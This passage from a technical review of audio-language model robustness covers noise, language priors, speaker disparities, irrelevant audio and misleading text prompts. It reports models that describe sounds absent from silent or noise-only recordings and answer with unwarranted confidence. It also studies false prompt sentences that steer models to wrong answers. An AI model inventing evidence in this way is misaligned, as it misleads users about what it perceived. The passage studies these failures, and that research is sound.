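The score also depends on which noise the experimenters use for calibration. Qwen2.5-Omni's score on speech questions rose in white noise, as expected, when the directions came from white noise alone. When they came from a mix of white noise, crowds, traffic and machinery, the score went from 1.84 on clean audio to 2.01 at 10 dB, 1.80 at 0 dB and 1.77 at −10 dB. By this measure, the model was less disturbed in the loudest noise than on clean audio. *SEE* describes the rise across noise types as consistent, but its summary scores match the averages for music and sound questions, with speech left out.

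The score also cannot rank models by robustness. Step-Audio 2 mini scored 2.14 on clean music questions, close to Qwen2.5-Omni's 2.46 at −10 dB. The score is most useful for tracking one model in one kind of noise, if someone has first recorded that noise on its own.

### How the language prior repairs words and invents them

Older speech recognisers combined the sound and the language prior explicitly:

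$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{sound}) \propto P(\text{sound} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the sound fits the words, and the second is the prior. Audio-language models don't calculate the two separately, but the formula is still a good guide to how noise affects them.

When noise makes two words harder to tell apart, a model relies more on which one is likelier in context. Suppose someone says "fifteen" in a sentence where "fifty" is four times as likely. In a quiet room, the sound might fit "fifteen" 100 times better than "fifty", so the model favours "fifteen" by 25 to 1. In loud noise, the sound might fit "fifteen" only twice as well, so the model favours "fifty" by 2 to 1, which would be right if the person had said "fifty". Once the noise hides the difference completely, the model favours "fifty" by 4 to 1 whatever the person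 said. Relying on context therefore helps the model recover likely words but makes it more prone to errors on unlikely ones, which tend to include names, doses and account numbers.

Transcripts make this process visible because they show every wrong word. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open speech recognisers that differ in how they use language. Wav2Vec2 turns sound into letters without a language model. Whisper's decoder, which writes the words, learned its language from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. The other five pass the encoder's output to a language model with its own text training, as audio-language models do. The team added recorded noise from a public collection at 20, 10 and 0 dB.

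On Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,000 short recordings of American speakers, noise at 0 dB raised the word error rate from 4.7% to 7.4% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and from 7.8% to 12.1% for Whisper-large-v3. Both rates grew by a factor of just under 1.6, but the rise in percentage points was smaller for Qwen3-ASR (2.7 against 4.3), so whether it is more robust depends on whether the increase is measured in relative or absolute terms. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that stronger language priors compensate better for noise, but the two systems also have different encoders and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prior.

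#### Compression

The team also examined how much each system compresses the audio before passing it to the language model. IBM's Granite-Speech compresses it the most of the five. It uses a Q-former, a small network that summarises a stretch of sound in fewer vectors. If each vector represents more speech, the model could lose more words when one is damaged.

Ginjala and colleagues report that stronger compression went with larger losses under every kind of corruption they tested. Their most detailed figures are for masking, in which 30% of each recording was set to silence. The table shows each system's word error rate on Fair-Speech and the number of words it added to the transcripts.

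| Recogniser | Compression | Clean (%) | 30% masked (%) | Increase (points) | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | low | 4.7 | 33.9 | 29.2 | 1,353 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | medium | 6.6 | 35.8 | 29.2 | 4,552 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | high | 8.0 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 10,187 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | high | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.4 | 7,689 |

The ranking by error rate fits the claim about compression, but most of that ranking was already present on clean speech. The low-compression and medium-compression systems both lost 29.2 points under masking. The two Granite systems share one encoder but differ by 4 points, so compression can't explain that gap. Compression may matter under noise, but this experiment doesn't show that it determines how much a system loses.

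#### Invented words

The insertions are better evidence for an effect of compression, since even the smaller Granite system added more than five times as many words as Qwen3-ASR. About half of Granite's insertions were repetitions, compared with 3% of Qwen3-ASR's. Whisper-small, the smallest Whisper in the test, inserted the most words, with 51,797, or about two per recording, and 86% of them came from loops in which it kept repeating a phrase. A decoder predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so when the audio provides little information, a repeated phrase can become the best evidence for another repetition. Wav2Vec2, which has no such decoder, almost never looped.

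This also happens without noise. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed a suggestion to "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", a likelier English sentence with a different meaning, in a test on clean recordings of speakers with Indian accents. It added 9.6 words for every 100 in these recordings, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B added only 0.7. A language model trained on a lot of text can therefore invent far less than a decoder trained only on transcripts.

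### Unequal effects across speakers

Ginjala and colleagues measured inequality between groups of speakers by dividing the highest group word error rate by the lowest. On clean Fair-Speech recordings, Black and African American speakers had the highest error rate in all nine systems. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate was 8.5% for these speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. All the speakers read from the same prompts, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain the gap.

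At 0 dB, the ratio between ethnic groups' error rates shrank in most systems, to between 59% and 97% of its value on clean speech. Granite-Speech-8B was an exception, and its ratio rose by 12%. The disadvantaged group can be worse off even when the ratio shrinks. If two groups' error rates go from 3% and 9% to 10% and 20%, the ratio falls from 3 to 2, but the gap grows from 6 to 10 percentage points.

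Noise widened the gap between accents in Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the system that had been the most equal on clean speech. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, the ratio of its highest to lowest error rate among accent groups rose from 1.82 on clean speech to 2.96 at 10 dB. The size of this increase is uncertain because the groups at the two extremes are small, with 51 recordings by speakers with African accents and 99 by Canadians, whose error rate happened to fall in noise. The gap between larger groups also widened, but by less. The error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for US accents.

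A plausible reason is that, when pronunciation is less familiar, the sound may fit the correct word only slightly better than the alternatives even in a quiet room. A little noise would then be enough to make the model rely on its prior, which comes from text that is mostly standard written English. The experiment measures the errors but doesn't test this mechanism. Common Voice also takes many sentences from Wikipedia, which language models usually see in training, so the model may be recalling some of the sentences it appears to repair.

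Inserting a pause equal to 75% of a recording's original length raised Whisper-large-v3's error rate from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England, mostly because the model invented words, but lowered it from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents. A single test on clean speech can't predict which group a decoder's invented words will affect.

### Answering when the speech is gone

Unlike a transcriber, a model answering questions can respond that it can't tell. In the *AnchorPrompt* experiments, Mousavi and colleagues measured how often three unmodified models picked an answer when the recording was clean, silent, or mixed with white noise at −20 dB. The rates for clean recordings below are calculated from the share of questions each model declined.

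| Model | Question set | Clean (%) | Silence (%) | −20 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SAKURA | 83.8 | 59.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAU | 97.0 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAR | 85.6 | 35.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | SAKURA | 89.7 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | MMAU | 92.8 | 39.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | MMAR | 87.0 | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | all three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

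Audio Flamingo 3 answered every question in all three conditions. With a written instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient, it still answered at least 99.8% of them. Qwen3-Omni, by contrast, answered only 9 to 28% of the questions at −20 dB, depending on the set. Guessing therefore isn't inevitable in this kind of model, and models can also learn to decline through further training.

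Both Qwen models answered more often in silence than in noise, although silence contains no evidence and noise at −20 dB might contain a trace. One untested explanation is that the models recognise loud hiss as something covering the recording but detect no problem in a silent file. Both models also answered most often on MMAU, where the wording gives the most clues to the answer, as the no-audio tests below show.

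Ordinary accuracy counts a refusal as an error, so a model that refuses to answer can score lower than one that guesses. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on MMAR at −20 dB was at most 9.3%. On an accuracy curve this looks worse than Audio Flamingo 3's guessing, although a response saying that the recording is inaudible would be more useful to a user.

### Explanations of sounds that aren't there

A model's explanation of its answer gives some indication of where the answer came from. In their earlier faithfulness study, Mousavi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Omni and the reasoning variant of Audio Flamingo 3 explain their answers for recordings at −20 dB and others that were completely silenced. Some explanations described sounds that nobody could have heard. Audio Flamingo 3 often did this even when the recording was silent. Qwen2.5-Omni frequently wrote that it could hear no signal.

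A 1-to-5 rating measures how closely the reasoning matches the reasoning for the clean recording. If the rating stays high when the sound is gone, the content of the reasoning must come largely from the question. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning averaged 3.57 at −20 dB and 3.65 in total silence. Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning about animal sounds averaged 2.45 and 2.35 in the same two conditions, partly because an explanation that reports hearing nothing can't resemble one that describes a dog.

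These averages don't show how many explanations contained an invented sound. Two explanations can also get a middling rating because they discuss the same answer options in similar words, even if neither makes a false claim. Qwen2.5-Omni also wasn't always cautious. Its average rating on MMAU was 3.39 in silence, and in the *AnchorPrompt* test it still picked an option for 73.3% of the silent MMAU recordings. The two tests used different prompts, so asking for reasoning may have made the model more likely to mention the silence.

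An invented sound can also influence the answer. In a separate experiment, Mousavi and colleagues altered the written reasoning and asked the models to answer from the altered version. When another language model reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning, the answers rarely changed. When the team cut the reasoning short, introduced mistakes or replaced it with filler text, the answers changed more often as the team altered more of the reasoning. This suggests that the models use their written reasoning when they answer. If the same holds at −20 dB, a model that writes "a dog barks twice" about a recording of pure hiss will treat the bark as evidence.

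Audible speech can also lead a model to invent sounds. Mousavi and colleagues took recordings in which both speech and background sounds matter, and silenced one or the other. Both models' answers were further from the reference answers when the background sounds were missing. The researchers suggest that the conversation made it easier for the models to invent the missing sounds. For instance, a model might report rainfall because two people are talking about the rain.

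### How much does the wording give away?

López and colleagues tested how well models can answer from the prior alone by giving text-only language models just the questions and answer options. The table compares these models with two audio-language models that were given the clean recordings.

| | MMAU (%) | MMAR (%) | MMSU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.7 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, text only | 34.8 | 32.2 | 37.8 |
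| Llama 3.1 8B, text only | 37.5 | 32.4 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, text only | 48.3 | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, with audio | 68.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, with audio | 73.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 |

Google's Gemma 3 answered almost half of MMAU's questions correctly without the audio, while SALMONN, an early audio-language model, scored 33.7% with it. The wording of the questions helps much less on MMAR, where even Gemma 3 scored only about 3 points above random choice. On MMSU, the three text-only models had similar averages but different strengths. Gemma 3 scored 49.3% on reasoning and 29.2% on perceiving the sound itself, while the other two scored about 31% on reasoning and 56% on perception.

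Some of the clues have nothing to do with knowledge, such as the length of an answer option, which noise doesn't change. In the data that López and colleagues analysed, the longest option was correct 45% of the time, and the four audio-language models they tested picked it in 43 to 52% of cases.

Tests with text-only models may understate how many questions audio-language models can answer without audio. In the test by Foo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7% on MMAU without audio, about 14 points more than the text-only Qwen2.5-7B in the table. The prompts differed, which may explain some of the gap. Qwen2.5-Omni may also have learned which answers are common from training on audio questions.

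Noise can't remove the points a model gets from a question's wording alone, so accuracy falls less steeply as noise increases. In *AnchorPrompt*'s pooled white-noise tests, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MMAU fell from 73.4% to 67.8%, a relative loss of less than 8%. But if the model could score 48.7% from the wording alone, the audio added only 24.7 points, and noise removed almost a quarter of them. On MMAR, the same model lost 8.0 points, which looks like a similar drop, but if wording alone gives 33 to 36%, noise removed roughly 40% of the audio's contribution.

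This calculation is approximate, because a model that starts declining to answer loses the points it could have earned by guessing. Measures of agreement have a similar weakness, since a model that chose an option from the wording will probably choose it again in noise.

Replacing the recordings with noise is a second way to check whether a model can answer from the wording of the questions alone. The near-chance scores in *The World is Not Mono* suggest that the wording of its questions revealed little about the answers.

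A flat curve can also result from a low score on clean audio. *MDAR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds questions from scenes in 500 Chinese films. On the 1,500 single-choice questions, random guessing scored 24.8%. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 22.2% with the recordings intact, so noise could hardly have lowered its score further. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.7%, which left much more room for a drop.

*MDAR* also shows how much a transcript can replace the sound. A pipeline of GPT-4o Audio and the text-only language model DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.1%, more than any single audio-language model in the test. Most questions evidently don't require the music, the tone of voice or the background sounds, so noise could do much more damage by covering the dialogue than by covering only those.

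Long recordings can make a model rely more on the prompt, even without added noise. *BLAB* (Ahia, Bartelds and colleagues, 2025) tested audio-language models on recordings that average 51 minutes, with tasks such as counting speakers and finding when someone mentions a film. It concludes that the models rely more on the prompt than on the audio. This leads to very low scores on tasks that ask for exact times, because the prompt doesn't reveal, for example, that an advertisement starts 31 minutes in. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average on these tasks, at about 3 out of 100, which leaves little room for noise to lower the scores either.

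*BLAB* also includes questions that are hard to answer from words alone. For its emotion ratings, Ahia and colleagues scored each stretch of speech once from the sound and once from the transcript, and kept only the stretches where the two scores clearly disagreed. A model that relies on the words will tend to answer these questions wrongly, so testing them with added noise would show more of what the model can no longer hear.

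## Does background noise disturb a question asked in text?

Irrelevant audio affects a model's answers to typed questions, but it changes which questions the model gets right much more than how many. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee added silence, hiss or everyday recordings to written questions that need no audio. The two models with the most detailed results lost between 0 and 4.4 points of accuracy, while 9 to 17% of their answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

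### Six models and an irrelevant clip

The questions came from three text tests: GSM8K (math word problems), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU. Each model answered the same text questions with no audio and then with three kinds of clip: five seconds of silence, five seconds of white Gaussian noise at −40 dBFS, or a recording from FSD50K, a public collection of music, environmental sounds and sound effects.

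Li, Lin and Lee tested six open-weight models: Qwen2.5-Omni with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Voxtral with 3 and 24 billion, Phi-4-multimodal and DeSTA2.5-Audio. They used greedy decoding for all except Voxtral, which they ran with a little random sampling, as its developers recommend, so some of its answers would probably have changed even without a clip.

All six models lost some accuracy. The larger versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral were steadier than the smaller ones, and accuracy fell more on MMLU than on the other two tests. The table shows accuracy for two of the models, with the influence rate in brackets (both in %).

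| Model and test | No audio | Silence | Noise | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 79.2 | 79.2 (10.2) | 78.6 (9.6) | 77.9 (10.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 77.6 (9.0) | 77.1 (10.1) | 76.5 (11.4) |
| Phi-4-multimodal, GSM8K | 81.2 | 80.2 (13.0) | 80.3 (14.4) | 79.0 (14.6) |
| Phi-4-multimodal, ARC-Challenge | 78.8 | 76.3 (15.7) | 74.4 (16.6) | 75.4 (16.2) |

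Many of these drops are too small to distinguish from chance. By the paired formula for the margin of error, none of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's six results differs clearly from zero, and its largest loss is 1.4 ± 1.9 points. Four of Phi-4-multimodal's losses are clearly different from zero, including all three on ARC-Challenge, where noise lowered its score by 4.4 ± 2.3 points.

### One score, 134 changed results

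Silence left Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's GSM8K score unchanged at 79.15%, or 1,044 of the test's 1,319 questions. But the influence rate of 10.16% means that 134 results changed. Since the total stayed the same, 67 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 67 from wrong to right.

Silence changed 67 of the model's 1,044 right answers to wrong ones (6.4%) and 67 of its 275 wrong answers to right ones (24%). GSM8K has no answer options, so the model could hardly have reached the correct numbers by guessing. It must already have been close to solving the 67 problems it newly got right.

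The model has to process an audio clip even when it is digitally silent. Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder produces about 25 vectors per second of audio, so a five-second clip adds about 125 vectors to the sequence, probably more than the typed problem adds.

Adding a silent clip to a text question changed the correctness of more answers than replacing the silence with sound. On GSM8K, adding silence changed the correctness of 10.2% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's answers and 13.0% of Phi-4-multimodal's. Replacing the silence with noise changed 5.7% and 8.3%, respectively, and replacing it with an FSD50K recording changed 8.6% and 11.2%. The FSD50K recordings vary in length, so some of the additional changes compared with noise may come from duration rather than the sounds themselves.

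### Loudness, duration and temperature

Li, Lin and Lee also tested the five-second noise clip at −60, −40 and −20 dBFS on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. Accuracy fell and the influence rate rose with each increase in level. Noise at −20 dBFS has 10,000 times the power of noise at −60 dBFS and is about as loud as speech in an ordinary recording.

Accuracy also dropped and more answers changed as the clips of silence or noise grew longer, from 1 second to 5, 10 and 30. A 30-second clip adds about 750 vectors to Qwen2.5-Omni's input.

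The third sweep varied the decoding temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Phi-4-multimodal were fairly stable on GSM8K at low temperatures. At higher temperatures, accuracy fell more steeply with an audio clip than without one, and the influence rate rose sharply, especially for Phi-4-multimodal and with FSD50K recordings.

Part of that climb has nothing to do with audio. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* each time, the correctness of two independent runs differs with probability

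$$2p(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.9, this is 18%, even if both runs receive the same input. The rise in the influence rate therefore reflects both the clip's effect and random sampling. The steeper fall in accuracy is better evidence that high temperatures make irrelevant audio more harmful.

### Interference or borderline answers?

Li, Lin and Lee explain their results as interference between the two input channels, in which the model gradually mixes the irrelevant audio into the information it reasons from. A simpler explanation is that a model chooses some answers by a narrow margin, so any change to the input can alter them.

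Answers also flip when the input doesn't change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed text-only models by storing their parameters less precisely. Accuracy mostly changed by 2 points or less. However, up to 13.6% of answers across seven tests switched between right and wrong, as did 12 to 30% of answers on GSM8K.

Their analysis also explains why gains and losses in correct answers can balance. On MMLU, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model favored its first choice over its second by 76 percentage points when it was right, but by only 43 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one kind of 4-bit compression changed 13% of them, compared with 5% of the right ones. With silence, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B also changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

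Rewording a question has an effect of similar size. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased 989 GSM8K questions and tested models with deterministic decoding. For four models with accuracies between 78 and 85%, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across all wordings on 11 to 14% of the questions. The 10.16% for silence is slightly below that range, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because a majority over several wordings is steadier than a single second answer.

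A string of meaningless words is the closest text-only counterpart to a meaningless clip. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before questions from four text tests. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points. But its chance of answering a given question correctly shifted by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points, depending on the test, beyond the variation expected from sampling alone. Even ten tokens had a measurable effect, and longer strings generally had a larger one, much as longer clips did.

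In the same experiments, a model's answers tended to shift more on questions it was already unsure about, as the borderline explanation predicts. The correlation was modest, at 0.21, when uncertainty and shift were measured on separate samples.

So a second input channel isn't necessary for this kind of instability. That doesn't mean the changes are random. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated passages to yes-or-no questions about images and measured the margin *m*, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin with the passage followed roughly a straight line:

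$$m_{\text{with}} \approx a\,m_{\text{without}} + b$$

For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the line had a slope *a* of 0.55 and an intercept *b* of −1.05 on a test of whether objects are present. On that line, a "yes" that was six times as likely as "no" becomes a narrow "no", while every "no" stays a "no". Answers near the original boundary flipped most often, but the passage pushed answers in a consistent direction.

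Wang and colleagues suggest that the added tokens draw the model's attention away from the original ones, which weakens the original evidence. If audio vectors do the same, "interference" and "borderline answers" partly describe the same process. The remaining disagreement is whether audio disturbs a model more than an equal amount of irrelevant text would.

### Controls that would separate them

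The first control is a repeat run without audio. Answers can change between runs even with greedy decoding, because rounding can differ when software processes the questions in different batches. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options changed a closed model's MMLU answers about as often as asking again with the options in the same order.

An experimenter could test the two explanations by replacing the five-second clip with a harmless change to the text, such as adding about 125 tokens of pseudo-words or rewording the question slightly. If about 10% of the results still changed, there would be little reason to attribute the changes to the audio channel. If silence changed many more results than text of the same length, interference between channels would be the better explanation. The experimenter could also check whether the silence and the text changes affect the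 same questions.

In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant caption to questions that models had answered correctly from a picture, and some answers became wrong. Fewer became wrong when they replaced the caption with the same words in random order, another picture's caption, or filler of the same length. The caption's content therefore mattered, as well as the extra length.

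They also tested the reverse case by adding an irrelevant image to exam-style reading questions, which is closer to adding a useless audio clip to a typed question. With the image, seven models lost between 0.7 and 8.8% of their right answers, and models that were better at answering from the text alone tended to lose fewer. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B lost 6.4% of its right answers when given a silent clip, which is within that range, though the tasks differ.

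### An instruction and a majority vote

Li, Lin and Lee tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Phi-4-multimodal. The first was to put this sentence before each question: "Focus on the text or audio that contains useful information." The influence rate rose in five of the six combinations of model and clip on GSM8K, but fell in all six on ARC-Challenge. It fell most clearly for Phi-4-multimodal, from about 16% to between 11 and 13%, but that model's accuracy with a clip changed by no more than about a point.

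The instruction is a harmless change to the text, but even without audio it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's GSM8K score from 79.15% to 77.79%. That is a net loss of 18 questions, more than any of the three clips caused. The published results don't include the number of answers that changed in each direction, which would have provided the missing comparison.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added random pixels, blank canvases and unrelated pictures to text questions. Prompting the model to consider first what the image provides and what the question asks did not solve the problem with images either.

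The second remedy, self-consistency, worked better. The model generated eight responses at a temperature of 0.5, and its final answer was the most common one. This cut the influence rate by 21 to 57%. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K with silence, the rate fell from 10.2% to 4.3%. The method takes roughly eight times as much computation as generating a single response.

Accuracy rose too, but mostly because voting helps with or without an audio clip. With voting, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's GSM8K score rose from 79.2% to 85.5% without audio and from 79.2% to 85.3% with a silent clip.

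For Phi-4-multimodal on ARC-Challenge, voting made the loss from irrelevant audio larger. With FSD50K recordings, the loss grew from 3.4 to 7.5 points, because the score without audio improved much more than the score with it. On the 1,172 questions of that test, the published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 115 | 75 | 40 |
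| Vote over eight | 119 | 31 | 88 |

Voting should remove most chance changes and leave those that the clip causes consistently. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K, voting left almost no net loss, which fits the borderline explanation. Phi-4-multimodal's losses on ARC-Challenge are too one-sided to come from random flips alone.

Interference between channels still isn't the only possible cause. Phi-4-multimodal has a separate speech adapter, a set of extra parameters that modifies the language model. If the software switched it on only when a clip was present, the test compared two slightly different models. Comparing silence with noise avoids this problem because both conditions include a clip. In that comparison, 11.3% of the model's ARC-Challenge answers still switched between correct and incorrect.

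## Does noise make a model easier to mislead with text?

A false sentence in the prompt lowers accuracy far more than moderate noise does, but it is still unclear whether noise makes such a sentence more misleading. The only direct test found no stable effect, but it was small and did not include noise loud enough to hide the answer. Other recent studies compare how far different models follow text that contradicts a recording, but none reports how this changes with the noise level.

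### Two predictions

Suppose a recording contains a barking dog and the prompt states that it contains a crow. A model could treat the sound and the sentence as two pieces of evidence and weigh each by its reliability:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{crow})} = a + t$$

Here *a* is the support that the sound gives to "dog", and *t* is the support that the text gives it, which is negative in this case. In a quiet recording, the bark might fit "dog" 100 times better than "crow", while the sentence favours "crow" by 10 to 1. The model then favours "dog" by 10 to 1. In noise, the bark might fit "dog" only 5 times better, so with the same sentence the model favours "crow" by 2 to 1. Without the sentence, the model would still have answered "dog" in the noisy recording.

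In this example, noise makes the model easier to mislead even though the misleading sentence still favors the wrong answer by 10 to 1. The effect would be larger if the model also detected the poor recording quality and therefore gave the text more weight.

Alternatively, a model could follow the text on a fixed share of questions, however clear the recording is. Noise would then still lower its accuracy on the remaining questions, but wouldn't increase the share on which it follows the text.

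Noise could even make a model harder to mislead. The two Qwen models often decline to answer at −20 dB, and when they decline, they don't repeat the false claim.

When noise makes a recording unintelligible, a model can reasonably rely more on a text description of it, because the description is the best evidence available. But the model should not follow the description just as readily when the recording clearly contradicts it.

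### What one false sentence does

In the *AnchorPrompt* experiments, Mousavi and colleagues left the recording clean and put a sentence before the question that asserts a randomly chosen wrong option. They wrote seven templates for this sentence, such as "Context: this recording is believed to contain crow." The table shows accuracy (in %) without and with the sentence.

| Model | SAKURA | MMAU | MMAR |
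|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65.9 → 27.4 | 73.4 → 31.1 | 54.2 → 16.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.0 → 36.8 | 74.8 → 40.6 | 62.0 → 29.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68.2 → 8.2 | 75.5 → 29.7 | 57.8 → 13.0 |

The average loss is 41 points, compared with 6 points for white noise at 10 and 0 dB. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 8.2% on SAKURA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the sentence must have steered it to wrong options rather than just made its answers more random. A wrong answer spoken inside the recording lowered accuracy somewhat less on the same questions.

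Among these three models, greater resistance to noise doesn't mean greater resistance to false text. Audio Flamingo 3 lost the least accuracy to noise on MMAU and MMAR, but it lost the most to the false sentence on all three question sets.

The prompt presented the sentence as background information and gave no reason to doubt it. A person told what a recording contained might also defer to that description, at least if the sound was hard to identify. A stricter test warns the model that the text may be wrong.

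### Do models follow text because they hear badly?

In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) tests models on 57,602 pairs of a spoken sentence and a transcript in eight languages. The recordings come from Common Voice, and each transcript has one altered detail, such as "five cats" for "three cats". Billa warns the model in the prompt that the transcript may be incorrect and tells it to answer from what it hears. The model then chooses between the spoken version and the altered one.

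The main measure is the text dominance ratio, the share of valid answers that follow the transcript:

$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{audio}}}$$

Because there are only two options, a model that mishears the number also counts as following the text. The error rate with audio alone shows how often this would happen if the transcript had no influence. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

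| Model | Wrong with audio alone (%) | Followed the false transcript (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 7.3 | 23.2 |
| Ultravox | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.1 | 63.2 |

All four models followed the transcript much more often than mishearing can explain, but only Qwen2-Audio followed it in most cases. The models that made more errors on audio alone also followed the transcript more, as reliability weighting would predict. This is weak evidence for reliability weighting, because there are only four models and they differ in many other ways.

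Billa argues that poor hearing isn't the main reason models follow misleading text. When Whisper's transcript replaced the recording, so that both versions were written, Gemini followed the false one in only 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. Yet Gemini answered more questions correctly from the recordings (97.2%) than from the transcripts (93.9%). It got more information from the recordings than the transcripts contained, but relied on the recordings less when a written sentence contradicted them. The comparison slightly favours the transcripts because it leaves out the 7% of recordings in which Whisper got the decisive word wrong, but mishearing is too rare in Gemini for this to explain the gap.

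However, Gemini and GPT-4o both tended to follow text more in the languages they understood less well. Gemini followed the false transcript in 8.1% of English cases and 31.8% of Chinese ones, and GPT-4o did so in 11.3% and 42.8%. Across the eight languages, the correlation between accuracy on audio alone and text-following is −0.75 for Gemini and −0.85 for GPT-4o.

Gemini's accuracy on audio alone varies only from 95.7% to 98.8%, but accuracy on a two-option question can hide large differences in certainty. A model that favours the right word by 3 to 1 and one that favours it by 1,000 to 1 both answer correctly, but a sentence that favours the wrong word by 10 to 1 would mislead only the first. Models' training data also contains more text and speech in some languages than in others, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of audibility.

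#### Cleaner speech and clearer warnings

Billa also replaced all the recordings with synthetic speech, which has fewer hesitations and less variation in accent. If models followed text mainly because the speech was unclear, this change should have made all of them follow it less. Text-following fell by 4.2 points in GPT-4o, barely changed in Gemini, and rose by 2 to 4 points in the two open models. Billa suggests that the open models may have trained mostly on natural speech, in which case synthetic speech would be less familiar to them even if it is clearer to people.

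Changing how the prompt described the transcript had a larger effect. On the English and Japanese questions, Gemini followed the false transcript in 19.0% of cases with the usual warning and in 3.8% when the prompt called the transcript deliberately corrupted. So the model does adjust its use of text to how reliable the prompt says the text is. Adding noise would be the natural way to test whether it also adjusts to the reliability of the audio.

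#### A fine-tuning experiment that looks decisive

Another of Billa's experiments seems to show that hearing and text-following are unrelated. Billa trained two parts of Ultravox separately on conflicting examples. Training the layer that connects the encoder to the language model lowered Ultravox's accuracy on audio alone from 80.1% to 53.8% and raised its text-following from 49.4% to 75.9%. Training the language model instead lowered accuracy on audio alone by almost as much, to 56.3%, but cut text-following to 25.5%.

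This is weaker evidence than it appears. The second version of Ultravox chose the spoken version in about three quarters of the conflicts, and it scored 86.2% when the transcript was correct. It could hardly have done both without understanding the speech. Its score with audio alone was close to the 50% expected from random choice, but its training always supplied a transcript, so it may have lost the ability to answer without one rather than the ability to understand speech.

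The first version may be a better guide to the effects of noise. Billa interprets the result as the retrained layer producing vectors unlike those the language model had learned to use, so the language model relied on the text instead. Noise also moves the audio vectors away from their usual values. If Billa's interpretation is right, noise could make the model rely more on text for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

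### When the tone of voice contradicts the prompt

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on things that a transcript leaves out: the speaker's emotion, age and gender, and the background sound. There are three conditions. In the first, the spoken words contradict the sound, as when a cheerful voice reads a sad sentence. In the second, the words match the sound but the prompt describes it wrongly. In the third, both the words and the prompt point to the wrong answer.

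The table shows the median accuracy of the seven models and the share of correct votes from four people who listened to samples from the first condition (all in %). The people chose from a list, while the models answered freely.

| Question | People | Contradictory words | False prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 51.7 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 0.1 |
| Background sound | 75.0 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
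| Speaker's age and gender | 100 | 54.7 | 19.4 | 27.6 |

Misleading text swayed models least on questions about the speaker, which people answered without mistakes, and this fits reliability weighting. But in two of the three conditions, the text swayed models at least as much on background sound as on emotion, although people found background sound much easier. People misjudged the emotion about half the time, so a model that relies on the words for the emotion clips is partly responding to ambiguous sound.

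GPT-4o-Audio came closest to always following the prompt. It answered correctly in 93.6% of cases when the prompt stated the right emotion, but gave the prompt's wrong answer in 94.8% of cases when it stated a wrong one, even though the spoken words matched the emotion in the voice. Because such a model already follows the prompt almost every time, noise could hardly make it do so more often.

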